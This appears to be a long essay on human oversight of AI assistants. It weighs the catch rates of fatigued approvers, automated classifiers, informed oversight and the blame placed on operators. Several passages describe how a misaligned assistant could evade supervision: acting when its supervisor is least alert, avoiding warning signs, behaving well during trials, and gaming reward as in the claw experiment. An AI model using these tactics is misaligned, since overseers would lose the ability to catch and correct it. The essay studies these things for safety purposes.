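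Finally, they consider the reply that alignment will make oversight unnecessary, and respond that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on users' preferences cannot be relied on to fix the problem if users prefer output that makes them less careful.

A more modest version of this reply is harder to dismiss. As the worked example showed, when harm becomes rarer, a supervisor must make fewer false stops to be worth having, unless the possible loss is very large. So as an assistant improves, even if it remains imperfect, a tired supervisor could become worse than none for routine actions that people can undo.

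### False assurance and misplaced blame

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that American policymakers are making "a human in the loop" the default safeguard for AI in government, meaning that a person reviews what the system produces. This review can protect people only if the reviewer is able to do it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some emphasize officials' discretion to overrule it, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green finds that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they can't. An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by having an official sign each one. Discretion helps only if officials overrule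 the software mainly when it is wrong, and requiring meaningful involvement does not make them able to do that.

The second flaw Green identifies follows from this, which is that an agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial tool by citing a safeguard that does not work. Requiring human oversight creates a false sense of security and lets both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for harm the tool causes.

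Green studied policies on government algorithms, which often only give an official a score or recommendation. An assistant that takes dozens of steps is harder to oversee, so his doubts apply to it at least as strongly.

Weak supervision can increase harm if people rely on it when deciding how much access to give an assistant. Suppose Ruth would let an unsupervised assistant use only her calendar and invoices, but adds her mailbox because she will be approving its actions. If the added access doubles the number of harmful actions the assistant attempts and Ruth stops a fifth of them, 60% more harmful actions get through than if she had given it less access and no supervision. She would have to stop half of them to keep the number from rising.

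When harm occurs, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A maintenance job accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made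 the wrong decision, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had tolerated a recurring blockage for weeks.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped sounding the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing 228 people.

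Elish connects the blame that followed to how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Flight 447's autopilot had done this, so officially only the pilots could have failed. An AI company could reason similarly about an approval prompt. If Ruth taps "allow" on the fortieth request of the day and a contract goes to a stranger, the software has worked as designed and the company has a record that she authorised it.

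Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be most exposed to blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that the company was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the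 car's own automatic braking.

The best reply to these cases is that they call for a real supervisor rather than a nominal one. A proper gauge at Three Mile Island might have prevented the operators' mistake, and the Air France pilots could have recovered easily if they had understood their situation. Sterz and colleagues' conditions of causal power (being able to affect the system) and epistemic access (understanding the situation) can be used to tell the two kinds of supervisor apart. Elish does not oppose automation, and notes that it has made air travel significantly safer overall.

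Green's proposal is stricter because it requires evidence that the supervision works before anybody depends on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical support for any human oversight it proposed. The public would then review the case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This is compatible with the call for real supervisors, but it keeps the system out of use while nobody knows whether their supervision works.

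No public body will review Ruth's choice of assistant. The nearest equivalent would be for the company to test whether ordinary users catch harmful actions at the approval prompt. Until it had the results, the company would withhold any permission that is safe only if users catch those actions.

### When the assistant knows more than its supervisor

Even if Ruth is rested, has all the controls she needs and would not hesitate to refuse, she may be unable to tell a good action from a bad one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying difficulty in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. It arises when people training a system want to reward it for good work, but the system may have information about the work that they lack.

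Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an online reference entry, states the problem formally. An overseer B cares about some quantity U. A system A produces an action y and receives a reward B(y), the overseer's estimate of the action's true value U(y). If B(y) is an *efficient* estimate relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict in which direction the overseer will be wrong, then A expects to earn the most reward by doing the best work. If A can predict the overseer's errors, it can earn more by choosing actions that the overseer overrates.

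This can happen even if the overseer is smarter than the AI. A professor who could write a better essay than her student may still not notice that he copied his from a book she has never read. Christiano also gives the example of an AI that defends a computer system against attackers. Its overseers might see all the same records but miss what the AI can detect in them, and then they couldn't tell whether it had ignored a real attack.

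Heavier punishment solves this only in part. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 7, while copied work earns 9 if the overseer doesn't notice and a penalty of P if she does. If she notices with probability d, copying has an expected reward of 9(1 − d) − Pd, so honesty pays better only if

P > 2/d − 9.

The penalty must exceed 11 if the supervisor notices one copy in ten, and 191 if she notices one in a hundred. If she never notices, no penalty is enough. A penalty as large as 191 will also deter honest work if she sometimes imposes it by mistake.

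Ruth does not train her assistant, but if the people who trained it rewarded work that they could not check, it may be good at producing work that looks right, whether or not it is. This has happened in an experiment with a very simple system. A person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to move the claw between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grasped the ball.

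*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI systems that do safety research, predicts the same pressure in more complicated work. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the remaining mistakes are disproportionately the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. This weakens an important argument for human supervision, that Ruth and her assistant make different mistakes. They may well at first, but training can leave the assistant with the mistakes that people like her overlook.

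LessWrong's *Informed oversight* describes one attempted solution, in which the overseer sees the system's thought processes as well as its actions. She could then use everything the system knows when she judges it, but she would have to understand how it thinks. She might not need to understand all of its thinking, since ruling out harmful intent could be much easier than following every step.

### Thoughts that the AI does not think

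The researcher John Wentworth doubts that seeing the system's thoughts would be enough. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, AI Alignment Forum, 2022), he argues that a very capable AI could do great harm without ever thinking about deceiving anyone. He imagines himself in a policy dispute with a few dozen much less able people. At best they organise a small protest, while he finds the one or two officials whose decision matters and talks to them. He doesn't need to outwit the protesters because nothing they do affects his plan.

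The idea also applies on a small scale. Suppose Ruth's assistant tidies her mailbox and deletes an old exchange in which a client agreed to her fee. It never considered whether she might need the exchange as evidence, so she would find no lie in its reasoning. She could have prevented the loss by raising that question herself, but she did not think of it either.

In the comments, Buck Shlegeris replies that people could ask the AI directly, every five minutes if necessary, whether it is misaligned, whether it will end up disempowering them, and whether they will be happy with the result of the action it proposes. He thinks a dangerous AI would usually be able to answer these questions correctly well before it was powerful enough to ignore people. A wrong answer would then probably be deliberate. In that case the AI would be thinking about deception after all, and overseers who could examine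 its reasoning could find evidence of it. If the AI admitted to being misaligned, companies and governments would be far more inclined to slow down.

Wentworth sees three ways that supervising an AI by asking it questions can fail. People may not ask. The AI may give an answer that has little to do with its internal picture of the world, because nobody knows how to train a system to look up the answer there and report it faithfully. And people may not know which questions matter. If a supervisor asks whether she will be happy with an outcome, the answer can be yes even though the action has effects that she would hate but will never notice. Asking the AI what she should ask doesn't solve this, because she would have the same difficulty judging its reply.

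Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, points out that an AI running on computers that people control has easier plans, such as asking them for more resources. A misaligned AI that avoids these plans because they would reveal its misalignment is taking human reactions into account in its reasoning. Training might instead have given it a habit of avoiding them, but then its overseers had a chance to notice while the habit was forming.

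Shah's and Buck's arguments are strong for assistants like Ruth's, which people can still switch off, and asking questions takes her almost no effort. Wentworth illustrated the unreliability of answers with GPT-3, a model that only continued whatever text it received. Developers now train assistants to answer questions, which removes the crudest form of his objection but does not make the answers reliable, as Anthropic found when it trusted Mythos 5's written claims that it was in a simulation. Wentworth's point about unasked questions holds however truthful the assistant is.

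### Machines that help to supervise

Another commenter, William_S, suggests training an AI to criticise proposed actions and rewarding it when its criticism makes people expect to be unhappy with the result. This would reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. As he acknowledges, the critic might also learn to make good actions look bad, and another process would have to check the criticism.

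In debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which has the better case. Since one can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The person has to judge whether an alleged flaw is real but doesn't have to find it. Debate works only if deceptive arguments have flaws that an opponent can find, and if people can accurately judge whether alleged flaws are real.

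Other proposals use AI as a tool for human supervisors. A reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and can then rate far more behaviour than they could, which helps when training takes billions of steps. But in experiments, once people stopped supplying fresh ratings, the systems in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly. Users could help by reporting when an assistant misunderstood them or went beyond what they had asked. Ruth can much more easily say that the assistant wrote to someone it should not have contacted than predict the long-term effects of its work.

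These methods all depend on checking work being easier than producing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expects this to hold even for academic research. An audience member gave the example of digital signatures, which are very hard to forge without the secret key but easy for anyone to verify. Most of an assistant's work has no such test. Ruth can verify the address on an email, but not whether sending it was wise. Leike himself says nobody really knows how well the methods for supervising advanced systems work.

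Automated supervisors also bring back the problem of shared mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that shared weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes may make AI systems' errors more correlated than people's. Using two different models would help, but if their developers trained them on much the same text, it would probably help less than using two independent ones. And if the supervising AI is itself misaligned, Ruth has to worry about it as well as the assistant.

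Even so, a machine can take over some checks completely. Ordinary software can compare the recipient of every email with a list of Ruth's clients. It isn't affected by fatigue or by instructions hidden in a message. Anthropic already offers an automated reviewer for judgements too varied for a fixed rule.

### Support, automate or withhold

The evidence on fatigue gives Ruth a reason to reserve approval prompts for the few actions she cannot undo, and to chase a month's invoices herself now and then. The evidence on nominal supervisors suggests that she should not grant a permission merely because she will be watching. Where the assistant knows more than she does, she should use software for checks that can be written as rules, and withhold access where neither she nor the software can judge the result.

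These remedies can interfere with each other. Automated checks that handle the routine cases give Ruth less practice, and the cases that still reach her will be the hardest. Bainbridge saw this in industry and thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training. Withholding access from the assistant protects Ruth when she is tired or when the assistant knows more than she does, but it takes away some of the help she wanted.

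Withholding access until an assistant is trustworthy also requires a way to tell when it is trustworthy. Ruth could start with low-risk tasks and grant more access based on the results. This would reveal many ordinary mistakes, but a misaligned assistant that recognised the trial could behave well until it ended. A year of correctly sent reminders is therefore good evidence that the assistant can send reminders, but much weaker evidence that it is safe to give it her password manager.

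## How often people notice that something is wrong

The value of Ruth's veto depends on her catch rate. The worked examples so far have assumed a value for that rate, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often people catch an AI assistant's harmful actions and hidden mistakes. The rates ranged from one in twenty to nearly all, depending heavily on the conditions under which people were checking.

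### Watching for something rare

The half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited goes back to the Second World War. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a large clock face whose single pointer jumped about once a second and occasionally made a double jump. People watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that performance had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

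An observer who reports fewer double jumps than before may see them less clearly, or may see them just as well but be more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that every event leaves the observer with an impression of some strength, and that she responds when that strength passes a threshold, called her criterion. Her sensitivity, d′, is the difference between the average strength of impressions from targets and from other events, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions.

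Suppose Ruth catches 17% of harmful actions at the start of an afternoon and stops 2.5% of harmless ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 1. By the end she catches only 5%. Her false stops would help to show why:

| What changed | False stops by the end |
|---|---|
| She is as perceptive as before but more reluctant to refuse | about 0.4% |
| She is less perceptive and her criterion has not moved | still 2.5% |
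| She has stopped reading about seven prompts in ten | about 0.7% |

If a supervisor is reluctant to refuse, making refusal easier would help, but if she has stopped reading, she needs fewer prompts or a break. Researchers have argued about the explanation since 1963, when one pair of experimenters blamed the criterion (how much evidence people need before they report a problem) and another pair blamed sensitivity (how well people can tell a problem from normal activity). Klein and Feltmate point out that periods of not looking at all are hard to tell from a mixture of the two.

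The operator supervising the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 often looked away from the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a trained and rested operator who had completed the test route 73 times with the software driving. Her employer had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

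The software detected something in the road 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified it as a pedestrian. It also held back emergency braking, partly to give the operator time to take over. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting.

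The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but they also called it a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a system that seldom fails. They cite research showing that people detect failures less well when failures are rare, so operators tend to become less watchful as a system improves. Uber filmed its operators with a camera in the car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also begun replacing two-person crews with a single operator about five months before the crash.

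One crash can't show how often operators notice danger, because nobody investigates the trips on which an inattentive operator avoided a crash by luck. But this operator was paid to watch the road and had nothing else to do, and the danger was a person in plain view, whereas Ruth has other work and sees her assistant's actions as text on a phone.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing approval prompts in Claude Code with auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews proposed actions in the user's place and sorts them into safe and unsafe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change, including an experiment on how well people review approval prompts.

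A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

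Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

This directly tests the idea that a person is a useful second check because people and machines make different mistakes. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. They caught only 6, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

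Anthropic gains from this result because it sells Claude Code, which customers can use for longer stretches if they don't have to approve each step. The design may also have made the testers do worse than real users would, since they were working on somebody else's project in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command should have been easier to spot because it was obviously dangerous and unrelated to their task.

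The experiment also does not cover an assistant that chooses when to act. The researchers inserted the command without regard to how alert the tester was. A misaligned assistant might act when its supervisor was least likely to notice, in which case the 5% figure would be a better guide than the average. Even 5% could be too high if the assistant also avoided actions that looked dangerous.

The fall from 17% to 5% resembles Mackworth's result but is weaker evidence of fatigue than it seems. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who answered more than 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start. Anthropic does not say whether refusals of harmless commands also fell, so we cannot tell whether testers became worse at spotting danger, grew more reluctant to refuse, or stopped reading.

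In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all of them. The planted commands are therefore better evidence than these approval rates that many people approve without reading. By the veto formula, a supervisor who catches 13.6% of harmful actions and refuses 3% of harmless ones is worth having if one action in five is harmful. If only one in a hundred is harmful, the supervisor is worth having only when the possible loss is very large.

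Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to let through almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. How often people catch problems at the prompt hardly matters for these users.

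People treat plans quite differently. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those users probably just wanted something else, so this figure doesn't measure how often people catch harm, but it does suggest that they read the plan. A plan describes the job in terms the user understands and arrives before she has approved dozens of other things.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own setting and may have done so to suit the job, and because an AI model graded the harm.

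### What the automated reviewer misses

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed action, but not Claude's explanation of it. The engineers removed the explanations so that Claude could not use them to cause a bad decision. Ruth reads such explanations every day, which puts her at a disadvantage to the classifier even when she isn't tired.

In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' assistants, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done something risky that the employee had not authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In later tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

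In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change to a project, and Claude overwrites part of the project's shared history to do it. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the request to tidy up as permission. The user would know at once that she had not meant to permit it.

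In such cases, a human supervisor can help by checking whether she asked for a command, which the classifier does badly. Ruth can usually tell this, even though she is a poor judge of whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic tells users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems, and its engineers concede that the classifier may be worse than having a person carefully check every action.

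In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans, which also affects people who never write code. But Anthropic's published figures come from Claude Code. They show how well a classifier recognises a command that would delete a database, but give little indication of whether it would stop an email that would offend a client.

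### Defects that look like finished work

People give an approval prompt a few seconds of attention. They might do better with more time and responsibility for the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding assistant, in two rounds of three. In each round the assistant produced one correct program, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the assistant. The instructions warned them that passing the tests did not guarantee a correct program.

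They resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The other 43 got past them at different points:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| She made only general checks, such as asking the assistant to check its code | 23 |
| She tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Her test exposed the defect and she did not recognise it | 5 |
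| She recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| She resolved it | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people made at least one check beyond the required tests, so doing nothing was rarely the reason they failed. But some checks were more likely to reveal a defect than others. For example, one program was supposed to total a customer's charges and refunds but ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

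Participants had little idea when they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had found the defect. Asking Ruth whether she is sure would therefore be a poor safeguard. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. People who caught one silent defect and missed another mostly rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught.

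Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Spending more time helps, but this comparison exaggerates how much, because fixing a defect also takes time. Successful participants also spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A system that measured attention by clicks and keystrokes could easily rate careful supervisors as inattentive.

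More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so someone who has delegated work to assistants for a year may be quicker at it without being any better at catching their mistakes.

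A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when the assistant had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single success is enough to restore people's trust, and Ruth would be least careful during the long runs of good work that persuade her to grant more access.

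Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. They chose better what to check, but did not check more often. Feedback had also helped Mackworth's watchers. Practice may explain part of the gain, and the gain may not last outside a laboratory, because nobody tells Ruth which of last week's reminders contained a mistake.

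The overall rate of 39% depends on the defects the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another, even though a pilot had not shown such a gap. The two experiments also involved different people and errors, so it would be risky to conclude that careful review is exactly three times as good as approving prompts. But both experiments indicate that people miss most problems when nothing draws attention to them.

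### Watching an assistant use a website

Much of Ruth's supervision concerns websites, where she can see what the assistant sees. Some sites use "dark patterns", designs such as pre-ticked consent boxes for sharing personal data, which steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built imitation shopping, video and social media sites containing 16 such designs. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser assistant, Operator, on the other eight. The supervision was somewhat artificial, because participants watched recordings. They could pause, let the recording run to show approval, or skip ahead to object.

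Supervising the assistant worked better than doing the task alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally well for four and worse for two. Averaged over all the designs, people avoided the trap 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. Each design had only about 11 people in each condition, so the results for single designs are rough.

The supervisors do not deserve all the credit. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 traps and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Under supervision, people avoided those 11 traps at least nine times in ten. The five on which Operator had stopped to ask gave much worse results:

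| Design | Person alone | Person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, supervisors avoided these five traps 54% of the time, compared with 33% when they worked alone. People apparently look harder when they are asked for a decision, but they still have to work out for themselves what is wrong. Many participants thought having to register was normal, so they saw no reason to object.

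Supervision also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing manipulative designs slightly less often when they supervised than when they worked alone. Some looked only at the product the assistant had picked. One participant accepted its choice of bin bags, then returned to the site and discovered they were too small. Much of the improvement came from stopping the assistant whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This caution protected people from traps they had not seen, but it would not have led them to stop an assistant that always did what they expected.

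### When the human and the AI both judge

The classifier in Anthropic's experiment was much better than the testers, so combining their judgments gained almost nothing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, looked for a better way to combine human and AI judgments. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects from factual accuracy to deception, and had more than 420 people and a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, answer them. Then they tried rules that used the human answer when the model's confidence was low.

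On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance. Humans were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between them could therefore have reached about 78%, but the researchers had no way to recognise in advance which questions the humans would get right and the model wrong. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

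Some of the questions came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents secretly sabotage their tasks. Neither humans nor the model did well on these questions, which are the closest any of these experiments comes to a misaligned assistant. Humans scored 42.2% and the model scored 57.8%. People tended to notice warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine technical work.

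Showing people the model's suggestions produced automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The researchers showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the gain was 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People were mostly adopting its right answers, and they did not become clearly better at catching its errors.

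The raters were members of the public, and the results could differ with experts or another model. Still, the results suggest that Ruth should form her own view before she reads a machine's verdict, particularly where she has knowledge that the machine lacks.

### More than one chance to notice

A low catch rate at each prompt sounds less alarming if a harmful plan takes several steps, because Ruth needs to recognise only one of them. If she catches each step with probability c and her looks are independent, she misses all n steps with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. Her chance of catching the plan is therefore

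1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

For a plan with five visible steps, this gives:

| Catch rate per step | Chance of catching the plan |
|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 23% |
| 13.6% (average tester) | 52% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 61% |

So an average tester would catch a five-step plan about half the time if her chance of noticing each step were the same whether or not she had missed the earlier ones. That is unlikely when one person is watching one plan. If she is tired at the first step, she is probably tired at the second, and if she does not know what a command does, she will not know when it appears again. She may also see the second step as more of the same because she approved the first.

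Differences between supervisors further lower the chance of stopping the plan. Suppose half of supervisors catch 27.2% of harmful steps and the other half catch none. The average is still 13.6%, but the chance that a randomly chosen supervisor stops the plan falls from 52% to 40%. In the extreme case, 13.6% of supervisors catch everything and the rest catch nothing, so five looks are no better than one. Any such difference has this effect, because extra looks help most when a supervisor has a moderate chance of noticing and don't help those who would never notice.

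*Looks Fine to Me* provides a small check on how large these differences are. Dissanayake and colleagues report that 16 people resolved exactly one of their two silent defects. The totals imply that six others resolved both and 13 resolved neither. If resolving one defect were independent of resolving the other, about 18 people would have resolved one, five both and 12 neither, so the participants did not divide neatly into those who notice and those who don't. However, the two tasks were unrelated and separated by feedback, whereas five steps of one plan, minutes apart, have far more in common.

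Dependence can also help Ruth. If the second step looks odd but not bad enough to refuse, she may examine the third more closely, as participants did after a visible failure. A misaligned assistant would have good reason to avoid giving her that warning.

The formula also counts a catch at the last step as a success, but if the third step sends the contract to a stranger, refusing the fourth or fifth comes too late. She can prevent the harm only at the first three steps, and with a 13.6% chance of a catch at each, she does so about 35% of the time. A plan may also consist of steps that are all harmless by themselves, which leaves her nothing to catch at any single prompt.

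### When nobody is looking

These experiments all showed someone the harmful item. In a real incident, hours or days may pass before anyone looks. AISI's staff, for example, took three days to learn of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, and until then their ability to recognise a harmful action made no difference.

A simple calculation shows how the catch rate and the time between reviews combine. Suppose harm begins at a random moment, leaves a lasting trace in the records, and Ruth reviews those records at regular intervals of length T. On average she first sees the trace after half an interval, and she needs 1/c reviews to notice it. The average delay is therefore

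T × (1/c − ½).

If she reviews the records daily and notices the problem in 39% of reviews, she discovers it after about two days on average. At 13.6%, it takes her nearly a week. These figures are optimistic because they again assume that each review is independent, and someone who has overlooked an entry once may well overlook it again. Reviewing twice as often would halve the delay if she stayed equally careful, but she would gain almost nothing if she were only half as careful each time.

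### Where to spend attention

Ruth will do best if she shifts her attention away from the many small requests. The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and having a person check every command as well barely helped. She can leave routine, reversible actions to the classifier and fixed limits, provided she treats whatever they miss as a real risk.

The plan is worth reading carefully because she sees it before anything has happened and can compare it with what she wanted. Irreversible actions, which she reserves for her own approval, should reach her early in a session or after a break. In Anthropic's experiment, people were more than three times as likely to catch a dangerous command early on as after 50 prompts. The question she can best answer at such a prompt is whether she asked for the action.

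Ruth needs some checks that do not depend on her feeling suspicious. People in the coding study relaxed after a single success, and their confidence barely indicated whether they had missed a problem. Ruth could pick one finished job a week at random and spend ten minutes checking it. Before opening it, she could think of a case whose answer she already knows, such as a client who has paid half his bill. To choose a good case, she has to know how the work could go wrong, and the coding study suggests that this knowledge comes from skill in the work itself, not from practice with assistants.

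## What a supervisor must understand

A supervisor who reads every approval prompt can still let a harmful action through because she does not know what it means. European law makes this kind of understanding part of oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges suppliers to build certain AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to:

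1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the system's output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system is high-risk if it serves a safety function in certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. Lawmakers have postponed the article's duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

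An assistant that chases invoices and sorts mail would not normally fall under the article, because neither task belongs to a listed area. The product Ruth bought still might. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system is treated as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if such uses remain feasible and foreseeable.

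Even where the article applies, it does not ensure that anyone understands the system. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act requires providers to design for oversight and recommend measures to their customers, but does not clearly oblige the customers to carry them out. They also think it naive to assume that a person can follow an AI agent's behaviour in real time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's focus on providers does not deal adequately with two causes of over-reliance, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the tests.

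### Perceiving, comprehending and projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley, who studied pilots, gave a standard account of what it means to understand a changing situation. In 1995 she divided this understanding, called situation awareness, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean for one's goals, and projecting what will happen next.

Suppose Ruth gets a prompt on her phone to allow a new mail rule that moves messages from one client into a folder called Invoices. If she reads the prompt, she has perceived the action. To comprehend it, she has to remember that this client owes her money and realise that the rule will apply to all his future messages. To project its effects, she has to foresee that his next reply will skip her inbox, so she may miss his promise to pay and let the assistant send him a sterner reminder.

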